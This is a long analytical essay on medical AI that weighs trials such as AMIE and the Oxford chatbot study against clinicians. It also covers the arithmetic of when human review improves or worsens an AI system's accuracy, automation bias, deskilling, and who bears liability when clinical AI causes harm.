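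Eight weeks after 98 patients attended their appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output determined each final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%). Other doctors compared AMIE's lists and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

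Even this standard was partly circular. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the researchers scored AMIE against a clinician's presumed diagnosis. That clinician had usually received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, although in 16 of the 60 survey responses clinicians reported having no chance to read it. AMIE could therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses used to score it. Its accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, which is consistent with such influence, but those complaints may also have been easier to diagnose.

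The comparison with clinicians has the same problem. The clinicians had AMIE's notes as well as their own examination, so the researchers in effect compared AMIE alone with clinicians who had AMIE's help. The study had only 98 patients, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, though they did speak to patients about three of them, including one in which AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. The lack of stoppages is reassuring, but even if 3% of conversations were dangerous, a run of 100 would include no dangerous ones about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

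### The chatbot alone and the chatbot in use

Patients may not benefit from a system even if it can give the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios to imagine facing at home. They asked participants to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the best action in each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

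When the researchers gave them the full scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was no worse at choosing an action and was better at naming conditions.

The transcripts show that users often left out symptoms, and that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then failed to pick the right suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and users' final choices were hardly more accurate than the full set of suggestions. The chatbots also made mistakes. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care,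 but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The trial shows that a system's own score doesn't reliably predict how well people do when they use it. In several scenarios, a chatbot scored over 80% on related examination questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with language models that played patients, and these got better results than real people. The participants weren't actually ill, however, and newer models might ask better questions. The trial also didn't compare chatbots with clinicians, so it cannot show that doctors are better.

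This last finding is also relevant to Microsoft's test, where the model that held the case file answered questions accurately and in clinical language, which frightened patients often can't do. Giving the output to a doctor instead of a patient may not solve the problem, since in several trials doctors working with AI scored lower than the AI alone.

### From examination questions to patient outcomes

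Researchers can test a medical system in settings that come progressively closer to ordinary care. The usual order is examination questions, written cases, old patient records, and then current patients, with the system's output hidden from their clinicians. Randomised trials that measure patients' health come last and provide the strongest evidence.

Examination questions are the easiest test to run, but they now reveal little about the best models. LLMs achieve near-perfect scores on licensing examinations, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), but these examinations poorly reflect the complexity of practice. A study of prenatal diagnosis, *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, tested both in one examination. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on questions about patients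 even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. Models may also do well by exploiting patterns in their training data. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that such a model could fail on unfamiliar cases.

Written cases, or vignettes, require more reasoning, but someone has already selected and tidied the facts. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 29 vignettes to 21 models. The models were consistently weakest at listing the possible diagnoses and did better at the final diagnosis and at management. This is a concern for software meant to act early in a visit, when several explanations are still possible.

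Old records are messier and come from real patients. The emergency experiment with o1 used them, as did Microsoft's second set of cases. Ferber and colleagues (2026) went further by letting a system work through a simulated hospital record and request procedures. It diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. But the cases covered only eight diagnoses, and the software generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries.

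In silent running, the system processes current patients' data, but nobody caring for them sees its output. A hospital can then discover, for example, that half its blood results arrive too late for the software to use, without putting anyone at risk. AMIE's trial was silent for treatment plans, which the researchers stored and compared later, but not for diagnoses. Silent running can't show how doctors and patients will respond to advice, where most of the failures in the Oxford trial arose.

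A randomised trial that measures patient outcomes can show whether a system outperforms clinicians. One group gets care that involves the system and another gets usual care, and the researchers count missed diseases, complications or deaths in each. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced such a comparison, in partnership with Included Health, which provides care remotely. Google has since said that the study is under way, but gave no results in that announcement. The study concerns AI within virtual care, so even a good result might not support a system acting alone.

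The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, shows that most of the field is still far from the top rung. It lists eight comparisons of AI with physicians, including the o1 study and that of Ferber and colleagues, and the AI scored higher in all eight. Six used written cases or patient actors, and the most realistic tests in the other two used old hospital records. None randomised real patients to care from a system alone. According to the supplement, such findings do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care.

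It also describes nine benchmarks that measure different abilities, which suggests that no single score could establish medical superintelligence. One of them, SCT-Bench, tests whether a model revises its answer appropriately when new information conflicts with the old. Another, NOHARM, uses 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Across 31 models, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety was only moderately correlated with scores on existing benchmarks, so a hospital can't assume that the model with the most medical knowledge is also the safest.

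### How an average hides a failure

A system can beat doctors overall and still be worse for some patients. Suppose a screening programme photographs 1,000 people with an eye disease, 900 with a new camera and 100 with an old one.

| Camera | People with the disease | Software finds | Doctors find |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 900 | 855 (95%) | 792 (88%) |
| Old | 100 | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 915 (91.5%) | 872 (87.2%) |

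The software finds 43 more cases than the doctors overall, but among people photographed with the old camera it misses 40 cases, while the doctors miss 20. If the programme publishes only the bottom row, readers won't see that those patients are worse off with the software.

A second programme buys the same software but uses the old camera for half its patients. The software's sensitivity there is 77.5% and the doctors' is 84%, so the ranking reverses even though the software hasn't changed. If *s* is the share of diseased patients photographed with the old camera, the software finds 95 − 35*s* per cent of cases and the doctors find 88 − 8*s* per cent. The two are equal when *s* is about 26%. A buyer who knows only the averages from the first programme can't tell whether the software would find more cases than the doctors at her own clinic.

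The same arithmetic applies if the groups are young and old people, or patients with typical and unusual symptoms. A trial needs enough people from the weak group to find it. If a trial included only 20 diseased patients with old-camera photographs and the software found 12, the software's true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A trial that reports no subgroup failure may have been too small to detect one.

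More than half of the urgent visits at the practice where AMIE was tested were by people over 60, but only 39% of the trial's participants were known to be 50 or older. The researchers excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, did not speak English as their primary language or had only a mobile phone to type on. These exclusions were reasonable for a first test, but they left out many of the people who would find a typed conversation with software hardest.

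The software can change too. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched AMIE from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays. They expected little loss of quality, but the pooled results do not describe either version exactly. Newer models have replaced o1 and are probably better at the same tasks. A hospital that installs one would still need to test it on its own patients, because the published results are for a different model.

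### What can be claimed now

The evidence is strongest for narrow image reading. The IDx-DR trial measured how often the software detects diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics, where it was meant to be used. The trial doesn't show that the software reads retinas better than eye specialists, because the software was scored against expert readers' judgments. It also didn't measure whether patients kept more of their sight, although researchers in breast screening have gone on to run large randomised trials. But for many people with diabetes, the realistic alternative to the software is no eye examination that year, so the test can be well worth having even if it doesn't outperform a specialist.

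Given a written case, the best systems now identify the correct disease more often than individual generalists do. This is well supported for difficult published cases and fairly well supported for patients ill enough to need hospital care. Saying that the systems diagnose better than doctors would overstate the evidence, because most of these comparisons left out specialists and teams, and a person had usually gathered the facts first. Results on the hardest cases also provide very little evidence about false alarms among people who are mostly well.

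The claim that AI outperforms clinicians is weaker still for managing a patient over time. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 simulated cases, each involving several visits by a patient actor. Specialists judged AMIE non-inferior in management reasoning, meaning that any shortfall was within a limit set for the trial, and judged its plans more precise. The test suited the system, because the cases followed British clinical guidelines, which AMIE's designers had built it to consult. Real patients stop taking their tablets, can't afford the drug or return with a different problem, and the Boston clinicians' more practical plans suggest that knowing how to handle such problems still matters. So far, AMIE's developers can claim that it matches primary care doctors in a simulation,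 but not that patients under its care would stay healthier.

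## Whether a human reviewer makes the result better or worse

A doctor who checks software's output will catch some mistakes, but she will also sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. As the software improves, there are fewer mistakes for her to catch and more correct outputs she might wrongly change, so her review can harm patients when the system is good even if it protected them when the system was mediocre.

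### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system is right in a share *a* of cases, and a doctor reviews every output. She corrects a share *c* of the system's errors and overturns a share *w* of its correct outputs. After review, the correct decisions consist of the correct outputs she left alone and the errors she corrected:

accuracy after review = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Review helps if this is greater than a. That happens when she corrects more cases than she spoils, or (1 − a)c > aw. Dividing both sides by w(1 − a) gives a simple test:

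c/w > a/(1 − a)

The table uses invented numbers. The reviewer corrects 40% of errors (c) and overturns 5% of correct outputs (w), so c/w is 8. She reviews 10,000 cases from each of four systems.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Accuracy after review | Ratio c/w needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 400 | 84% | 4 |
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 89.5% | 9 |
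| 95% | 200 | 475 | 92.25% | 19 |
| 99% | 40 | 495 | 94.45% | 99 |

The reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the system is right about 89% of the time (8/9). She reviews the best and worst systems with equal care but improves the results of only the worst. In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, the University of Pennsylvania bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel made the same point using the example of an AI system that is right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who caught 40% of that system's errors would make the results worse if she overturned more than about one in 2,500 correct outputs.

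The test treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. When the harms differ, the right-hand side must be multiplied by the average harm a spoiled output causes divided by the average harm a correction prevents. With a 95% accurate system, the reviewer needs a ratio of 19 if all errors are equally harmful. If each correction prevents five times as much harm as each spoiled output causes, she needs only 3.8, so her ratio of 8 is enough.

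For example, in the IDx-DR trial of retinal screening, the software cleared 581 people, 25 of whom had the disease. Suppose an eye doctor re-read only those 581 sets of photographs, and caught missed cases and raised false alarms at the same rates as the hypothetical reviewer. She would find 10 of the missed cases and send about 28 healthy people to a specialist. Overall accuracy would fall from 89% to about 87%, but many patients would think finding the 10 cases was worth the extra referrals.

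Both c and w may change as the system improves, though the test assumes they stay the same. c may fall because the remaining errors are harder for a person to spot, or because a reviewer who rarely sees an error stops looking. But w may also fall if she learns to leave good outputs alone. If w fell to 1% and c stayed at 40%, review would break even at a system accuracy of nearly 98%, so better software doesn't always make review harmful. The formula also leaves out the harm from waiting for the reviewer, which can be serious when treatment is urgent.

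### The argument for removing the doctor

In the JAMA viewpoint *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla reviewed research published since January 2024 and concluded that LLMs match or outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. A doctor whose job is to correct the AI's errors would therefore probably make care worse.

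Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes a forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for cognitive medical tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". The forecasters make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They also concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better.

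Two of the four stand to profit if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, which, even if true, is a poor defence of any of them. But the claim about doctors and AI working together rests mostly on experiments that other people ran, which readers can judge directly.

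### What happened when people and AI worked together

The main source is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium.

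On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54 compared with the AI alone). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings are relevant to laws that require a person to decide.

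One set of experiments used the same format and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and classifying photographs of birds. People judging hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than the AI alone. From these scores, participants in the hotel task must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a specialist may improve an AI's decisions in cases where a generalist would make them worse.

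These experiments mostly predate generative AI, which includes LLMs. That is a problem for the JAMA viewpoint, which dismisses another meta-analysis because nearly all of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But newer evidence supports the viewpoint. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35).

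The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the AI agents may have made undetected errors. Comparing the combination with the better performer also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because when two measurements are noisy, the higher one is often higher partly by luck. This probably explains some of the loss, but can hardly explain most of a medium-sized one.

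Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses. An average loss across hotel reviews, bird photographs and X-rays doesn't show whether a cardiologist who checks software's readings of heart scans will make them better or worse. The two analyses give hospitals reason not to assume that review helps, but a hospital still has to measure the effect for its own task.

### Doctors as reviewers

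The medical evidence is more limited. The JAMA viewpoint cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which, according to Medical Economics, doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. On that evidence, having a doctor review the AI's decisions would add expense without improving accuracy, but it would not make the results worse.

In the most frequently cited trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The model alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who could use it, according to epocrates. Toma and Yusupov (2026) point out in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that, in randomised studies, access to an LLM does not significantly improve doctors' reasoning in some settings.

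The physicians in the trial had a chatbot, decided for themselves what to ask it and wrote their own answers. They weren't given the model's finished answer to approve, so the 16-point gap doesn't show that ordinary human review makes results worse. A doctor who receives a completed report would probably depart from it less often. The trial mainly shows that giving doctors a good tool doesn't guarantee that they will get good answers from it.

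*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested conditions closer to those in a hospital. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but the predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same image and were likely to be misled by the same features. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these errors, it was usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

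*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply in which Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 visits by real patients. An AI system questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made her own. The physicians' recommendations were worse on average than the AI's. This is better evidence than any written case, but some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the study doesn't necessarily show what happens when a physician reviews them.

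Studies in Kenya give mixed evidence on whether clinicians do better when AI checks their work. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician decides whether to act on the warning. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of diagnosis and treatment than those without it. In a later randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, LLM decision support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the trial's main outcome, according to Ranji in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*.

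Whether AI assistance helps depends on the alternative. Clinicians with AI assistance perform better on average than unaided clinicians, which is the relevant comparison for a clinic that can't legally or practically let software act alone. But they often perform worse than the software alone, which is the relevant comparison for a clinic that could let it do so.

### Which replies meet the argument

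John Whyte, who heads the AMA, answered the JAMA viewpoint by asking whether people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. He also wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but that medicine is not a collection of tasks. These remarks are better arguments against replacing doctors than for having them review everything, and neither shows that a doctor should check the software's work on a task it does better. A hospital could have a doctor examine and comfort the patient with chest pain and still accept the software's reading of her ECG as final.

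He had stronger objections to the evidence. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his complaints that many of the studies are unblinded simulations and that some do not support the authors' conclusion. The cardiologist Eric Topol likewise said AI's superiority was unproven because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Emanuel replied to Whyte that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four years. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it gives a hospital no reason to remove its reviewers now.

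Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as making a diagnosis or following a guideline, rather than whether patients get better. Decades of work on the quality of healthcare have shown that these steps can improve without patients getting better. His objection is sound, but his main example, the Kenyan trial, is an odd one to use against this viewpoint because it tested clinicians who had help from AI. Emanuel could cite it as another case in which combining clinicians with AI failed to help patients.

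Robert Wachter, also of the University of California, San Francisco, concedes more. He agrees that AI will often beat people at diagnosis and management when someone gives it a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He disagrees about how much else doctors contribute and how long patients will value it. That disagreement concerns the future of the profession and leaves the argument about review mostly intact.

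A comment published with Prasad's essay addresses this more directly. In most of the experiments, an expert had prepared a complete and accurate case, so the physicians had no false facts to correct. Real medical records contain mistaken diagnoses that staff have copied from one note to the next for years, and a doctor may discover these by talking to the patient. If this is common, the experiments underestimate c because they leave out the errors that doctors are best placed to catch. This is still a hypothesis, and the study of 461 visits is some evidence against it, because the doctors had met the patients and still did worse.

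The JAMA article is right that review can make a good system worse, and that in experiments it usually has when the AI was the better performer. But its general rule is too strong, because a reviewer can improve the results of software that is far more accurate than she is. For example, if a system is 95% accurate and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors while overturning only 1% of its correct outputs, accuracy rises to about 96%.

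### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept the machine's errors, which lowers c. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, and it raises w.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 AI-trained doctors. Half received some flawed recommendations from an LLM, and the other half only error-free ones. The doctors who saw flawed advice scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors could have ignored the advice, but many evidently didn't. The trial was small, but it suggests that training in AI may not be enough to make doctors reliable reviewers.

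About 75% of the studies that have looked for algorithm aversion have found it, according to Medical Economics' account of the JAMA viewpoint, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. An expert's greater knowledge helps her spot errors, but she is also more confident in her own mistaken objections.

A hospital that reports only how often a reviewer overrides the system hasn't shown whether she improves accuracy. Suppose the system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and she overrides it 100 times. Accuracy rises to 100% if she overrides only its errors and always gets the right answer, but falls to 80% if she overrides only correct outputs. Her override rate is 10% in both cases.

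Extra work and legal risk can also push a reviewer to accept the software's answer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that the software flags as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she risks liability if the software turns out to be right. She may go along with the software even if she trusts her own reading of the scan more.

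### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists were debating whether experts should override formulas long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgments about people with predictions from a formula that a clerk could apply to the same information. In the studies he found, which covered outcomes such as success in training and return to prison, the formula nearly always did at least as well as the expert.

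Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer learns that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a cast that won't fit in a cinema seat. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, so the observer should ignore its prediction.

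This is the best argument for letting people override a machine, but it is narrow. The broken leg is a fact that the formula doesn't have, anyone can verify it, and it almost settles the question. A doctor has a similar reason to override software that recommends a drug if the patient has just told her about a severe reaction to it that nobody recorded. She doesn't have that reason if she knows only what the software knows and simply feels that this patient is different.

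Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions like the broken leg, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. In the terms used above, aw exceeds (1 − a)c. A hospital could ask reviewers who override the software to name the fact it lacked. This would probably reduce mistaken overrides, but it would also add to the paperwork that discourages the endocrinologist from making a correct one, so the hospital would have to check how both rates changed.

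### Reviewers who lose practice

*Deskilling* is the loss of human ability through reliance on a machine. If it affects reviewers, c falls over time even if the software never changes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight such growths. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients after its introduction than before.

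The comparison was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It covered a few centres and a short time. It also measured how well doctors searched for growths without help, which is a different skill from noticing when software highlights the wrong thing. The finding is a good reason to worry about doctors' skills, but it doesn't show that they became worse at reviewing the software's output.

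Toma and Yusupov expect deskilling to get worse if software takes over the easy cases, because doctors would be left with the hardest ones and little routine practice to prepare for them. They have no measurements to support this argument. The JAMA article uses deskilling to argue against relying on human review in future, but someone else could use it to argue for less AI now. Emanuel himself says that hospitals will need doctors who can work without software during power cuts and cyberattacks. Doctors will therefore have to keep practising on some cases unaided, even if software should otherwise decide alone.

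### Making review better

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight requires people who can recognise when something is wrong and who have the power to act on it, enough time and clear responsibilities. The 12-second signature allows too little time to meet this standard, even if it meets the other conditions. But more time costs money and helps only a reviewer who knows what to look for.

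A common proposal is for the doctor to record her own reading before she sees the software's. She then can't simply adopt its answer, and any disagreement alerts the hospital to a doubtful case. But the hospital also needs a good way to settle disagreements. If the doctor's reading always prevails, the final result is exactly as accurate as the doctor alone. Sending disagreements to another specialist would avoid this, but it would miss cases in which the doctor and the software make the same mistake, and it would lose most of the time the software was supposed to save.

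Reviewing selected cases can help more than reviewing all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time in the 10% of cases it marks as low-confidence. If the reviewer from the first table checked every case, she would lower accuracy to 92.25%. If she checked only the low-confidence cases, she would correct 120 errors in every 10,000 cases and spoil 35 correct outputs, raising accuracy to 95.85%. The gain depends on how well the system's confidence ratings identify the outputs that are likely to be wrong.

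Experiments give this idea some support. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They showed a small gain over whichever did better alone, but with so few results, it could easily have been chance. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, but they warn that the experiments that did so may have differed from the rest in other ways.

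Hospitals can also plant errors by inserting cases with a known wrong output into the reviewer's queue, counting how many she catches, and removing them before they affect anyone's care. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted errors keep reviewers alert and make c, the share of errors they catch, much easier to measure. Estimating a c of about 40% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 92 errors. A 95% accurate system would take about 1,840 ordinary cases to produce that many, and the hospital would have to find out the right answer in every one. However, planted errors may be more obvious than real ones. The hospital also needs to include difficult cases with correct outputs, or it will reward a reviewer who objects to everything.

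In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 update found that people using AI improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but it reports no such benefit when the pair is compared with whichever of the two does better alone.

### Rules that take review for granted

Many rules rely on human reviewers whose performance nobody has measured. The legal scholar Ben Green made this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed system and point to the human reviewer as the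 safeguard. Without the reviewer, the agency might have had to show that the system was good enough to use.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a similar case about medicine. They write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The EU's AI Act, however, doesn't require a doctor to approve each medical output. Their main objection still applies wherever a hospital relies on such approval, which assumes that clinicians who already lack time can care for their patients and also reliably catch the errors of software whose workings they can't see. They add that the arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

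Neither argument shows that review never works. The people who classified birds were very good at the task. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports its proposed form of oversight. A hospital would have to report how many errors its reviewers correct, how many correct outputs they overturn, and how much harm each prevents or causes. A hospital without these figures could still employ reviewers, but it couldn't use their review as a reason to accept a less accurate system.

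## Reasons for human authority that do not rest on average accuracy

Even if a hospital could show that its software makes fewer mistakes than its doctors, and that having the doctors review its output only adds mistakes, many people would still want a person in charge. Their reasons concern blame, patients' values and consent, the chance to object to a decision, and the danger that one faulty system will fail everywhere at once.

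Human authority can take several forms, though people often treat these reasons as support for a single rule, under which a person decides every case. A clinic could instead let the software's result stand unless the patient asks for a person to review her case. It could also make a named person answerable for the whole system, with the power to change its settings or switch it off, even if she never sees an individual case. These arrangements differ greatly in cost, and a good reason for one may not justify another.

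### Someone to answer for the harm

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. A machine that learns may act in ways neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. If it then harms someone, no one can fairly be held responsible. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

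Medicine relies heavily on holding people responsible. As *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* points out, a patient can sue a doctor who injures them, start disciplinary proceedings against her or, in extreme cases, see her prosecuted. These remedies require an identifiable person. Software has no licence to lose, so having a doctor make every decision at least gives the patient someone to hold to account.

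However, the law can assign liability without finding anyone at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers under the directive, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026).

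A manufacturer also doesn't need to foresee each error to pay for it. Insurers can't predict which drivers will crash, but they can estimate how many will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system for renewing prescriptions causes one serious injury in every 10,000 renewals, and that the average claim costs $100,000. Insurance would cost about $10 per renewal, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has already obtained malpractice insurance.

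Compensation is only part of responsibility, since a patient may also want an apology or want somebody dismissed. A hospital can still hold people responsible for buying the system, setting its cut-off and deciding what to do about complaints, even if none of them could have foreseen a particular error.

A doctor's signature may even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. She argued that the operator can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The doctor with 12 seconds for each retinal report could easily be blamed for a missed case that she had very little chance of preventing.

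A court case in Alabama about a death and a screening tool for heart abnormalities suggests that this risk is real. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). A single case about a contract doesn't settle American law, and Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what the systems do. Still, the Alabama case shows that reserving the final decision for a doctor can protect the company as well as the patient.

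The responsibility argument therefore supports making a person answerable for the system. It supports having that person decide each case only if they have effective authority over the decision, because otherwise the patient has someone to blame but is no safer.

### Doctors, hospitals and developers disagree about who should pay

Doctors know they are exposed to liability. In a survey by the AMA (2026), 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices, and clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in it. In October 2026, the AMA proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. It argued that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when they don't control much of how the technology is developed and used (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians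 in liability for clinical AI*). The proposal also targets indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover another's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy of lobbying for new laws. Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* report that the AMA wants legislation that would:

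- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended;
- protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or not to follow its recommendation;
- make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product;
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

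The AMA has a reasonable case for each of these. But if a doctor is protected both when she follows the software and when she rejects it, requiring her signature does little to give the patient someone to sue. She would presumably still be liable for her own carelessness, such as using software on a child when its maker intended it for adults. The AMA therefore can't easily argue that doctors should make the final decision because they will bear the consequences, though it can still cite their judgment or their knowledge of the patient.

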